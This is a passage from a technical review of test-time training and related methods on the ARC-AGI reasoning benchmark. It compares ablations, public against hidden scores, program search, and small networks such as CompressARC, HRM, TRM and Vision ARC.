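| Single pairs instead of leave-one-out puzzles | 18 | 11 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 | 7 |
| No loss on the outputs of the example pairs | 26 | 3 |
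| Weights stored at lower precision to save memory | 26 | 3 |

Augmentation matters most. Without the transformed copies, training on each puzzle lets the model solve eight more puzzles instead of 24 more. Much of the gain therefore depends on the developers' assumption that rotating or stretching a puzzle doesn't change its rule.

Removing the transformations, the leave-one-out format or the separate adapters alone reduces the number of puzzles solved by 16, 11 and 7 respectively. These losses add up to 34, but the whole procedure adds only 24 because its parts depend on one another. Leave-one-out puzzles, for instance, probably help more when there are transformed copies of them.

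The smaller differences may be due to chance. Suppose the full system solved everything that a weaker version did, plus three more puzzles. If the two versions were equally good, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that the same version solved all three. For the shared adapter, which solved seven fewer puzzles than the separate ones, the same calculation gives 1 in 64. That is stronger evidence of a real difference, but it holds only if the shared adapter solved nothing that the separate ones missed. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that separate adapters help partly because each puzzle gets more trainable weights.

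In a later version of the paper, Akyürek and colleagues report that test-time training raised the score on 80 puzzles by 27.5 percentage points, or 22 puzzles. On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, the score of their model with 8 billion weights rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, a gain of 28.8 points. They warn that they chose settings such as the learning rate using the same 80 puzzles, which could inflate the result. The similar gain on the full set suggests that any inflation was small, though the 80 puzzles are among the 400. They also warn that the public puzzles may have been in the Llama models' original training data.

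The gain of 28.8 points isn't all due to the weight updates. The system that scored 47.1% also ran the model on several transformed versions of each puzzle and took a vote, while the 18.3% appears to be the score with neither. In a separate comparison of voting methods, Akyürek and colleagues found that each transformation did only modestly well alone, and the diagonal flip did worst. Pooling the transformations improved the results markedly. Their two-round vote beat a single round and came close to a hypothetical oracle that picks the correct grid whenever it is among the predictions. A better vote would therefore have gained them little, and solving many more puzzles would have required the model to produce the right grid more often.

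### Separating the training from the vote

Cole and Osman tested the two stages on the private set, adding the vote first and then the fine-tuning. They used three sizes of LongT5 but gave only the middle one, base, the full preparatory training. The small and large models got about a tenth as much.

| Model | Neither | Vote only | Vote and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, full preparatory training | 5 | 13 | 39 |
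| Small, about 10% of the training | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Large, about 10% of the training | 10 | 18 | 26 |

The vote multiplied the base model's score by 2.6, and fine-tuning then tripled it. Cole and Osman overstate these gains as 260% and 300%, when the increases are 160% and 200%. The multiples are also sensitive to chance because the starting score is so low. If the base model had solved eight of the 100 puzzles instead of five, a difference that could easily be luck, the vote's multiple would fall from 2.6 to 1.6.

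The gains are steadier when counted in puzzles. The vote added between five and eight puzzles for every model, though some of that may be due to beam search, which Cole and Osman switched on at the same time. Fine-tuning added 26 puzzles for the base model, but only seven for the small one and eight for the large one. Cole and Osman describe the benefit of fine-tuning as consistent across sizes and training regimes, which is true of its direction, but the base model gained more than three times as many puzzles as either of the others. They did not run fine-tuning without the vote, so we can't tell from this experiment how much their gains overlap.

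Franzen and colleagues added their components in the opposite order, with test-time training first, and tested on all 400 public evaluation puzzles.

| Components in use | Llama, 3 billion weights | NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory fine-tuning only, two sampled answers | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| Adding test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| Adding one candidate from each of 16 versions of the puzzle | 52.9% | 62.5% |
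| Adding the product-of-experts score | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Adding depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

The 18.3% baseline matches that of Akyürek and colleagues' larger model by coincidence, as the systems are different. Test-time training added 26 points for both models. Three changes to how the system finds and chooses answers then added 20.5 points for the smaller model and 27.1 for the larger. So roughly half of the improvement in the ARChitects' system came from the weight updates, and the other half from better use of the updated model. Because test-time training was added first, its gain includes any puzzles that the later changes could have solved without it.

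The cleanest separation comes from Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, who ran all four combinations. Their transductive model had 8 billion weights and had trained on 400,000 synthetic puzzles. Their reranking step works on the same principle as the ARChitects' scoring, preferring answers that stay probable across altered versions of a puzzle. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles the results were:

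| | Without reranking | With reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Without test-time training | 29.1% | 35.3% |
| With test-time training | 39.3% | 43.0% |

Test-time training adds 10.1 points on its own and 7.8 on top of reranking. Reranking adds 6.1 points on its own and 3.8 on top of test-time training. Their gains overlap by about 2.4 points, or nine or ten puzzles, so they mostly solve different problems.

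A gain of eight to ten points is much smaller than the ARChitects' 26. One reason is probably that Li and colleagues' model started higher, at 29.1%, and had less left to gain. Another is that their test-time training was weaker. When Akyürek and colleagues applied their own training and voting to the same model, it scored 53.0%. They compare this with Li and colleagues' 39.3%, but that figure leaves out reranking. The fair comparison is with 43.0%, which includes it, so Akyürek and colleagues' pipeline gained ten more points from the same starting model.

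A version of Li and colleagues' transductive model, reduced to fit the contest's hardware, scored 18% on the private set without test-time training. Cole and Osman's large model also reached 18% with the vote alone. These results contradict Chollet and colleagues' claim that no transductive solver had scored above 11% without test-time training. Models with fixed weights did much worse than those with updated weights in 2024, but the difference was smaller than the 11% figure would suggest.

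Test-time training raised the score in all of these experiments, by 7 to 30 points. The gain depends on how much preparatory training the model has had, how many transformed copies the program makes, and how well the answering stage does without test-time training.

### Public scores against hidden ones

Most of the ablations used public puzzles, and systems of this kind did much worse on hidden ones.

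| System | Public evaluation set | Hidden set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects | 71.6% | 53.5% (private) | 18.1 |
| Li and colleagues, reduced version | 36.5% | 19% (private) | 17.5 |
| MIT and Cornell | 62.8% | 47.5% (semi-private) | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted directly | 21% | 14% (semi-private) | 7 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% (semi-private) | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 9% | 5% (semi-private) | 4 |
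| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% (semi-private) | −1 |

ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how the MIT and Cornell groups teamed up for the secondary leaderboard, combining Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training with Li and colleagues' models, including one that writes programs. The drop from 62.8% on the public puzzles to 47.5% on the semi-private ones is too large to be bad luck with 100 puzzles. It is also more than ten points, the gap above which ARC Prize's rule of thumb treats a score as overfitted.

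Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the ones their system had trained on. The hidden puzzles may also be harder. Cole and Osman say they are, and Chollet and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the sets differ in difficulty for people. But Greenblatt's system did just as well on the semi-private set as on the public one, and Berman's lost only five points. Both systems used general commercial models that their developers had not fine-tuned on ARC puzzles.

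A third possibility is that developers adapt their systems to the public set without meaning to. A team that tries dozens of settings and keeps those with the best public score will end up with settings that suit those 400 puzzles. The ARChitects did their preparatory training only on new examples of the 400 public training puzzles, to avoid exposing the model to ideas from the evaluation puzzles. With the same settings they scored 73.3% on ConceptARC, which Franzen and colleagues offer as a sign that the system was not overfitted. Their hidden score was still 18 points below their public score. Later improvements don't explain the gap, because their contest version had already solved 72.5 out of 100 public puzzles.

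Test-time training probably did not cause the drop. Li and colleagues' reduced system did not use it, and its score fell nearly as much as the ARChitects' did. Whatever mix of harder puzzles and overfitting is responsible, fine-tuned systems that scored around 70% on the public puzzles scored roughly 50 to 55% on puzzles that nobody had seen. MindsAI has no useful public score because, according to Chollet and colleagues, the team trained its model on the public evaluation set.

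Even the private score may be slightly inflated. Every contest since 2020 had used the same 100 puzzles, and participants had received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a tiny amount about the hidden answers, because teams can keep changes that raise their score.

### Scores without any change to the weights

Greenblatt's program-writing method did not change GPT-4o's weights. It tested thousands of candidate programs and had the model revise the most promising failures. This raised GPT-4o's score on the semi-private set from 5% to 43%. That gain is larger than any gain a team measured from test-time training alone, though the method used much more computing.

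ARC Prize reports that Berman went further with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His system had the model write a set of Python functions, tested them on the demonstration pairs, and used the best ones as the starting point for new variants. It repeated this several times, generating up to 500 functions per puzzle, and kept some variety among the candidates so that they would not all converge on a rule that fitted only some of the examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% when prompted directly and 53.6% with this system. The ARChitects had scored 53.5% on a different hidden set.

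The two results had very different computing budgets. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a contest entry had about $10 of computing, while entries on the secondary leaderboard could spend up to $10,000 on commercial models. They were surprised that a thousand times more computing did not produce a better score, and concluded that good algorithms matter more than scale. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that fine-tuning a small open model on each puzzle was the cheapest way to reach about 54% in 2024, but not the only way.

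Search also becomes expensive quickly. Chollet and colleagues estimate that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85% if it generated, tested and revised around 100 million programs per puzzle, more than 10,000 times as many as Greenblatt used. They estimate this would cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles, and conclude that a score means little unless the computing used to get it is also reported.

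The 2024 results look less impressive when compared with brute-force search. The best entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private set, but the organisers later found that all of that year's entries together had solved 49%. Those entries all used some form of brute-force program search. Chollet and colleagues call this proof that a simple strategy using fairly little compute could have scored 49% in 2020.

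That goes a little too far, because the 49% counts a puzzle as solved if any team got it right, whereas a real entry would have to pick two answers from everything the teams had proposed. The estimate does show that about half of the private set could be solved by methods with no claim to intelligence, as Chollet and colleagues say. Even if MindsAI solved all 49 of those puzzles in 2024, at least 6.5 of its 55.5 points must have come from the 51 puzzles that every 2020 entry had missed. The true number is probably higher, since test-time training and program search tend to succeed on different puzzles.

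### Induction and transduction solve different puzzles

To compare the two approaches fairly, Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same Llama model on the same synthetic puzzles. One version learned to write a Python program for the rule (induction) and the other to write the answer grid directly (transduction). In an early test on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, induction solved 18.8% with 2,048 sampled programs per puzzle and transduction solved 15.3%. Together they solved 26.5%, and each missed most of the puzzles the other solved.

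Any two neural networks that start from different random weights will solve somewhat different puzzles. To check whether this explained the result, Li and colleagues trained many copies of each version from different starting weights. Copies that used the same approach solved much the same puzzles, but inductive and transductive copies did not, so the difference comes from the approach.

The combined system tried induction first. If any sampled program turned every demonstration input into its output, the system used that program's answer. Otherwise it used transduction. About 9% of the programs that fit the examples still gave a wrong answer on the test input.

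At full size, with up to 20,000 programs per puzzle, induction solved 38.0% of puzzles and transduction with test-time training and reranking solved 43.0%. The combination solved 56.75%, so at most about 24% of puzzles were solved by both. Tests on ConceptARC gave a rough idea of each method's strengths. Induction did better on counting, and transduction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Li and colleagues also think induction has an advantage when a rule combines several ideas, because steps are easy to combine in code.

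They found the division surprising, since both versions should reach the same answers with unlimited training data. A result from Akyürek and colleagues suggests that limited training explains part of the division, because better adaptation to each puzzle let the transductive model solve many puzzles that had seemed to need an explicit program. Li and colleagues' original transductive model solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that their program writer solved. With Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training and voting, the same model solved 73.5% of them.

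The program writer solved 38.0% of the puzzles, and the improved model still missed 26.5% of those, or about ten points of the total score. Adding the program writer to the improved model raised the score by about that much, from 53.0% to 62.8%. Li and colleagues are therefore right that test-time training, at least in its 2024 form, did not fully replace program writing.

Chollet and colleagues make a stronger claim, that every top score in 2024 came from combining induction and transduction, and that either one alone reached only about 40%. They count the ARChitects among the combined systems. Combining the two approaches did help most teams, but the ARChitects won the contest with a method that, as Franzen and colleagues describe it, predicts grids directly and writes no programs. It scored 53.5% on the private set.

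### The puzzles that stayed unsolved

Because the private puzzles are secret, researchers can examine failures only on the public set. Li and colleagues sorted its 400 puzzles into five equal groups according to how often LeGris and colleagues' crowd workers had solved them. Every model did better than the average person on the hardest fifth and worse on the easiest fifth. On the groups in between, the models did about as well as people.

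Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Their synthetic puzzles came from short Python programs, and some rules that are simple in code are very hard for a person to spot. People can solve other puzzles at a glance by using prior knowledge that no program in the training data expressed.

Some of this pattern would appear whatever the models were like, because the puzzles were grouped by human scores, so people are bound to do badly in the hardest group and well in the easiest. With only about ten workers per puzzle, some puzzles also landed in an extreme group by luck. A solver with a similar average whose successes had nothing to do with human difficulty would also beat people on the hardest puzzles and lose to them on the easiest. The failures on easy puzzles are still real, and they matter for the question of unevenness. The full system's average of 56.75% was close to the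 crowd workers' 60.2%, but its mistakes did not resemble theirs, and it missed puzzles that most of them solved.

Details from Franzen and colleagues help show where the strongest open system, the ARChitects', failed. It scored 71.6%, leaving about 114 of the 400 puzzles unsolved. For roughly 18 of these, the correct grid was among the candidates but the scoring step did not choose it. For the other 96, the search never produced the correct grid because the model gave it a probability below 9% in all 16 versions of the puzzle. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% found the correct grid for 30 more puzzles but raised the final score by only 0.2 points. For the remaining 66 or so, the model gave the correct grid a probability below 0.5% even after training on the puzzle's own examples.

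A few of these may be due to flaws in the puzzles. Franzen and colleagues cite users' reports that one public evaluation puzzle has an ambiguous answer and that another is unsolvable as published. Akyürek and colleagues included the reportedly unsolvable puzzle among the 80 they used for their ablations, in the group they labelled "expert".

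## How much depends on training before the puzzle is seen

Almost every system with a high score on ARC-AGI-1 was trained on similar puzzles before being tested. The update for each puzzle might therefore teach the network a new rule, or it might select, from the rules the network had learned earlier, the one that fits the demonstration pairs. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) favours the first explanation, taking the gains from test-time training as support for the idea that ARC tests adaptation within a task and not only pretraining.

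If test-time training only selects among rules the network has already learned, a network that starts from random weights should solve almost nothing, because it has no rules to select from. A tiny adjustment that steers the network should also do nearly as well as changing all its weights, and the system should fail on rules unlike those it was trained on. If test-time training teaches the network new rules, it should work to some degree without earlier training, a full update should clearly beat a tiny one, and the system should be able to learn unfamiliar rules. Earlier training should raise the score in both cases, so a higher score alone can't show which explanation is right.

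Both could be partly true. In a puzzle about falling blocks, earlier training might teach the network to find and copy blocks. The network would still learn something from the update, but only the small last step, that the blocks fall.

### What the solvers practised on

Michael Hodel of MindsAI wrote RE-ARC, a library that generates new examples for the 400 public training puzzles and became one of the main sources of practice material. The new examples follow the same rules as the original puzzles. Hu drew 1,000 extra pairs per puzzle from it, which gave about 400,000 pairs illustrating 400 rules. The ARChitects practised on the same 400 rules. Li and colleagues' synthetic puzzles covered far more rules, and MindsAI added the public evaluation puzzles to its practice material.

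None of these collections contained the private puzzles, so simple recall can't explain the private scores. But the rules in the test sets may still resemble those practised in training. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* that one public evaluation puzzle is an exact duplicate of a training puzzle under a different identifier.

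The 2024 comparisons mostly varied what happened at test time and kept the training before it fixed. One exception is Cole and Osman's comparison, in which fine-tuning helped the fully trained model far more than the models with less prior training, though the models also differed in size.

Training before the puzzle is seen can achieve very little on its own. In *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, the developer N8Programs lists scores for a network with 50 million weights after different amounts of training. Without test-time training, it solved 0.75% of the public evaluation puzzles after training on 100 million tokens and 9% after 3 billion. With test-time training and a vote over 128 candidate answers, the 3-billion-token version solved 47.75%. The last two scores aren't directly comparable, because the 9% comes from a single answer to the untransformed puzzle and the 47.75% allows two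 answers. Even so, the gap is large enough that the network must either learn a great deal from the test-time update or already have many rules that it can't use without one.

### CompressARC, which starts from random weights

The most direct way to separate the two readings is to remove the earlier training altogether. Liao and Gu (2025) did this in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* with CompressARC, a network of only 76,000 weights. It starts each puzzle from random weights θ₀, trains on that puzzle alone for 2,000 steps, and then discards the trained weights, which exactly fits the definition of test-time training.

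CompressARC is based on a principle called minimum description length. Applied to a puzzle, this means looking for the shortest program that prints every grid, where any output is allowed in place of the missing answer. A program that stored the rule and applied it to each input would be much shorter than one that stored all the grids cell by cell, and it would fill in the missing grid using the same rule. So the shortest program should print the right answer.

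Nobody can search through all programs, so Liao and Gu replace the search with ordinary training. The network turns a block of random numbers, z, into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid. The program draws z from a bell curve with mean μ and spread Σ, and training adjusts μ, Σ and the network's weights to minimise

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted colours, known grids)

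The first term measures how much information z must carry about this particular puzzle, and is zero when z is pure noise. The second measures how badly the network reproduces the known grids, which include the test input but not the test output. Together they push the network to reproduce those grids from as little stored information as possible.

Liao and Gu followed this process on a puzzle where the solver must colour boxes according to their direction from the centre. After 50 steps, the network's answer had the dividing lines in the right places but no sensible colours. After 200, it had blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, and after 350, most boxes had the right colour for their direction. At the end of training, only four of the 18 parts of z still held any information. They recorded where the dividing lines ran and which colour went with which direction. A person would state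 the rule in a similar way, and the network's random starting weights can't have contained it.

The process is also fragile. In some repetitions of the same experiment, one of the four parts lost its information during training, and the network then usually failed to recover the right answer. Liao and Gu describe the run they analysed as a lucky one.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the 2025 contest, lists the graphics card as an RTX 4070. An ordinary image network that Liao and Gu trained under the same restriction solved three of 400 puzzles (0.75%).

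CompressARC is not trained before it sees a puzzle, but its design contains prior knowledge. Liao and Gu built it so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle changes its output in the same way, which removes the need for augmentation. They included operations that shift a grid by one cell or carry a value along a row, and separate storage for every combination of features, including a table that matches colours to directions. The network learned which colour went with which direction, but the space for that table was built in. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to decide what to build in, so what they learned from those puzzles went into the design instead of the weights. Chollet's formula counts this as priors rather than experience, but both are in the denominator.

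CompressARC's design also limits how far it can extend a pattern. When a puzzle calls for a long extension, it draws the first few cells correctly and guesses the rest.

### Training on every puzzle at once

Several small networks, trained on all the evaluation puzzles together and without any internet text, have scored about twice as high as CompressARC. The first was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025. It has 27 million weights and scored 41% on the public evaluation set. When ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private set, it scored 32% and cost $148.50 for 100 puzzles.

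ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* explains that HRM receives only a single input grid and an identifier for the puzzle. The identifier points to an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the shared weights until the grid and the identifier together yield the right output. The demonstration pairs can therefore affect the answer only through training, not through in-context learning, and HRM cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier was absent from its training.

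Sapient's researchers trained HRM on the demonstration pairs of 960 puzzles: 400 from the ARC-AGI training set, 160 from ConceptARC and the 400 evaluation puzzles that HRM would have to answer. They held back the test outputs, so the answers did not leak. But this is not test-time training as defined earlier, because the network prepares for each puzzle by also training on the other 959, and it never returns to θ₀ between puzzles.

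ARC Prize trained HRM on the evaluation puzzles alone, and its score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM is fundamentally a test-time training method with no pretraining, like CompressARC. The experiment only partly supports this, because HRM still trained on each evaluation puzzle alongside 399 others, using shared weights. ARC Prize acknowledged this limitation and guessed that training on each puzzle separately would lower the score to about CompressARC's, but did not have time to test it.

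A result from a different model supports the guess. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by mvakde, describes a small transformer, the standard design behind language models, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. As of early 2026, it was the cheapest system of this kind. It scored 44% on the public evaluation set when it trained on all the puzzles together, but 20% when it trained on each puzzle separately. More than half of its score depended on practice with other puzzles, many of them from the set it was tested on.

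Critics of the 67-cent result called it "training on test". mvakde correctly replied that the phrase refers to training on the test answers, which stayed hidden. Critics also objected that test-time training traditionally handles one puzzle at a time and that having all the puzzles at once is unrealistic. mvakde accepted this objection as valid but nuanced, and added the separate-training comparison partly in response. An earlier version of the model had also trained on the input grids, and in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde credited this change with a dramatic cut in cost. That explanation has not held up, because the later model trains only on outputs and does about as well with or without training on the input grids.

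The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is the best known of these systems. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, which revises a draft answer and a set of working notes for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Like HRM, it was trained on the evaluation puzzles' demonstration pairs together with other puzzles, and it has a learned embedding for each puzzle.

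Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how far TRM depends on those embeddings. They took the version that ARC Prize had used to verify the model and changed only the identifiers. It solved 40% of the public evaluation puzzles with the correct identifiers and none with a blank or random one.

The design makes the fall to zero unavoidable. If the demonstration pairs are not in the input, the identifier is the network's only clue to which rule applies, and without it even a person could only guess. Roye-Azar and colleagues hypothesize that the embedding works as a key that retrieves a program for one puzzle, and that the small shared network runs the program. If they are right, training on the demonstration pairs both creates the program and links it to the identifier. They also question how easily such a model could handle a new puzzle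 that has no identifier. The model would need more training to do so.

Recursion added little to TRM's accuracy. In the version that Roye-Azar and colleagues studied, accuracy was 38.25% after the first step of recursion and 40.5% at the end. Voting over 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle added more, raising the score from 29.25% to 40%. ARC Prize found that an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM, whereas letting HRM refine its answer during training doubled its score. According to mvakde, TRM's count of 7 million weights leaves out more than 100 million in the embedding table.

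ARC Prize (2025) groups TRM with CompressARC as "zero-pretraining" methods, in which all the training that matters for a task happens at test time. That description fits CompressARC, but TRM's test-time run is itself a long course of practice on hundreds of puzzles. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (R. McGovern, 2025) reports that full training takes about 750,000 steps, while the 2025 contest's time limit allowed only about 15,000, each with half as many examples. McGovern therefore trained the model on public puzzles beforehand and fine-tuned it during the contest, which restored the usual split between pretraining and test-time training.

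### Vision ARC

Hu also started from scratch and kept that division. Vision ARC treats each grid as a picture on a larger canvas and uses a standard image network to turn the input picture into the output picture. The network first trains on the 400 training puzzles and their RE-ARC examples. For each evaluation puzzle, it then starts from those trained weights and trains on augmented versions of that puzzle's pairs, which takes about 70 seconds on one graphics processor.

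Vision ARC therefore meets the definition of test-time training in every respect but one. As in HRM, the input contains a task embedding instead of the demonstration pairs, so the network can learn about the rule only through the update. In the language-model systems of 2024, the model could already use the examples in its prompt, and the update improved on that performance.

A single network scored 54.5% on the public evaluation set, and a combination of several scored 60.4%, matching the average crowd worker. That match holds only for the public puzzles, and other solvers have scored far better on those than on hidden ones.

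| System | Weights | Public evaluation score | Cost | Separate training for each puzzle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | About 20 minutes per puzzle | Yes, from random weights |
| HRM | 27 million | 41% | $1.48 per puzzle (semi-private run) | No |
| TRM | 7 million, plus embeddings | 45% | About 750,000 training steps in all | No |
| The 67-cent transformer | 8 layers | 44% | 67 cents for the whole set | No |
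| Vision ARC | 18 million | 54.5% (60.4% combined) | 70 seconds per puzzle, after preparation | Yes, after preparation |

### Varying preparation and test-time training together

The systems in this table differ in design, training data and compute, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of training beforehand. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, separated these factors for two of the systems, Vision ARC and TRM. They removed the RE-ARC examples from Vision ARC and the joint training on evaluation puzzles from TRM, and trained each system separately on each test puzzle from the same kind of starting point.

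They measured training by the number of pairs that the network processes:

B = D × V × P

The test-time training budget is D × V × P, where D is the number of original demonstration pairs, V is the number of versions of each puzzle (the original plus its augmented copies), and P is the number of times the network sees each version. For a puzzle with three pairs, Vision ARC's published settings of 51 versions and 100 repetitions give a budget of 3 × 51 × 100 = 15,300. TRM's published settings use 1,001 versions, which raises the budget to 300,300. The study combined both numbers of versions with both budgets, for four test-time settings. Before test time, each model had either no training or training under one of four settings, with 40 or 130 million presentations of the training puzzles. That gave 20 combinations for each model.

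The table shows the share of the 400 public evaluation puzzles that each model solved with no preparation and with the best of the four kinds of preparation.

| Test-time setting (versions, budget) | Vision ARC, none | Vision ARC, best | TRM, none | TRM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51, 15,300 | 26.1% | 34.9% | 2.4% | 31.9% |
| 1,001, 15,300 | 16.1% | 33.1% | 1.9% | 32.3% |
| 51, 300,300 | 34.4% | 40.0% | 10.4% | 35.1% |
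| 1,001, 300,300 | 35.5% | 39.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Vision ARC reached 35.5% from random weights, about nine-tenths of its best score with prior training. Because it started from random weights, stored rules can't account for that result. It also scored well above CompressARC's 20% without any of CompressARC's purpose-built operations, although it has an image network's built-in assumptions about space and benefits greatly from augmentation. The ordinary image network that failed in Liao and Gu's comparison is therefore not typical of what general-purpose designs can do without prior training.

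TRM behaved quite differently. With the smaller budget, it solved almost nothing from random weights but scored above 30% with prior training. Even with the larger budget, prior training nearly doubled its score. How much a system depends on prior training is therefore partly determined by its network, and results from one design don't carry over to another.

More test-time training helped both models in every comparison, typically by five or six points. Increasing preparation from 40 to 130 million presentations improved all eight of TRM's results but only four of Vision ARC's eight. Vision ARC did worse with preparation than without it in three cases, all of which combined preparation on 1,001 versions of every puzzle with the larger amount of test-time training. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each combination once, so differences of a point or two may be chance. They also warn against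 using the results to rank the two designs, since Vision ARC has more than twice as many weights as TRM.

Extra test-time training raises scores but takes much longer. Vision ARC took about two minutes per puzzle in the smaller setting, with 51 versions, and nearly 29 minutes in the larger one. This training must be repeated for every new puzzle, whereas training beforehand is done only once. When a network has a few minutes per puzzle, as in the 2024 contest, training beforehand is by far the more efficient way to raise the score.

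The study's results also give a rough estimate of how much RE-ARC helped. The published Vision ARC was trained on about 400,000 different pairs, with 40 million presentations in total, and scored 54.5%. With the same number of presentations and the same test-time setting, but only the 1,302 original training pairs in 51 versions each (about 66,000 pairs), it scored 34.9%. The two runs may differ in other details, but a gap of almost 20 points is large. RE-ARC adds no rules to the 400 in the training set, so the gain can't come from learning more rules. The more varied examples must have taught the network those rules, or the operations they share with other puzzles, more accurately.

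### Updating only the task embedding

Vision ARC's design allows an almost direct test of the selection reading. Its task embedding, a list of 512 numbers that makes up less than 0.01% of the model, determines which rule the rest of the network applies. Deliège and colleagues froze everything else and let test-time training adjust only the embedding. The network could then apply rules it had learned in earlier training, or blends of them, but could not change how it computed.

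| Test-time update | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | ConceptARC | Mini-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 17.2% | 14.4% | 34.9% |
| Embedding and all other weights together | 53.8% | 32.5% | 62.4% |
| Embedding first, then the other weights | 55.2% | 37.5% | 71.1% |

On ARC-AGI-1, selection in this sense solved about a third as many puzzles as the standard update. On Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles on small grids, training the embedding alone scored about half as high as the best method. The rest of the score required changing the network's other weights. The one-third figure for ARC-AGI-1 probably slightly underestimates what selection can do, because training may fail to find a suitable embedding. When Deliège and colleagues tried eight starting points for each puzzle and kept the best, the score rose to 18.5%, and applying two embeddings in sequence brought it to 20.3%. They thought that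 searching further would gain little.

The standard update does not appear to select an existing embedding. Deliège and colleagues gave Vision ARC copies of its own training puzzles as though they were new, so a suitable embedding was certain to exist for those it had learned. Adjusting only the embedding brought it back close to the original (among the five nearest) in 86% of cases. The standard update did so in 6.5% and often left the embedding near its random starting value. Freezing the embedding at random numbers or zeros hardly lowered the score, probably because the network trains on only one puzzle at a time and can store the rule in its ordinary weights without using the embedding. In HRM and TRM, hundreds of puzzles share the same weights, so the embedding has to distinguish them.

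Simple artificial puzzles showed the limits of prior training more clearly. In one set, each rule moved a single coloured cell by up to five squares horizontally and up to five vertically, which gives 121 possible rules. Vision ARC had already trained on the 400 training puzzles and their RE-ARC examples, but it solved 19.8% of this set when only the embedding could change. In another set, the rules moved a cell one step left or up, thickened it in one of two ways, or combined two of these changes, and it solved 67.3% under the same restriction. When all the weights could change, it solved every puzzle in both sets. The full update therefore taught the network rules that it could not learn by changing the embedding alone, even though the rules were very simple and each puzzle came with ten examples instead of the usual three or so.

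To see which rules selection can reach, Deliège and colleagues trained new copies of the network on some of the 121 moves and tested them on the others, again adjusting only the embedding. The copies could perform moves that lay between ones they had practised. After practising 33 moves, three in every row and column of the table of possible moves, a copy could perform almost all the rest. The copies failed on moves outside the practised range. One that had practised every purely horizontal and purely vertical move could not combine them into a diagonal move until it had practised some diagonals. The copies also could not add a move of one square to a move of three to get a move of four.

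This would be a serious limitation if it applied to test-time training in general, but the experiment covers only updates to the embedding. It shows that selection extends as far as blends of practised rules. Test-time training of all the weights goes further, though nobody has measured how much further with rules as complex as those in the evaluation set. Deliège and colleagues tried to predict which evaluation puzzles Vision ARC would solve from how close their embeddings were to those of training puzzles. Closeness was a useful predictor at the two extremes but of little use for the majority in between. They suspect that many evaluation rules lie outside the range of the training rules, but they could not check because ARC's puzzles come without written rules.

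It is also doubtful whether the network learns a puzzle's rule, even after a full update. Each ConceptARC puzzle has three test inputs that follow the same rule, so a solver that had the rule and could apply it would get all three right, and one without it would get none. After the two-stage update, Vision ARC solved 57.1% of the individual test inputs but all three in only 37.5% of puzzles. That is about midway between the 19% expected if its successes were scattered at random and the 57.1% expected of a perfectly consistent solver. So in many puzzles, the updated network solves some test inputs and fails others. This inconsistency rarely shows on ARC-AGI-1, because the great majority of its puzzles have a single test input.

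## ARC-AGI-2: where the gains stopped in 2025 and what changed in 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The ARChitects' system, which won the 2024 contest, fine-tunes its model on each puzzle. It had solved 56% of the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but solved only three of the 120 (2.5%) in the new semi-private set. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores and treats anything below 5% as noise, because a solver can get a few puzzles right by accident. OpenAI's o3, a commercial model that doesn't fine-tune on each puzzle, also fell, from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3%.

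### How the new puzzles differ

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids, ten colours and exact-match scoring of its predecessor, but Chollet and colleagues wanted to correct several faults in the older puzzles. Brute-force search could solve about half of the private puzzles. The public evaluation set was easier than the private set, so public scores predicted private scores poorly. Able people could solve more than 97% of the puzzles without much effort, which left no room to measure ability above that level.

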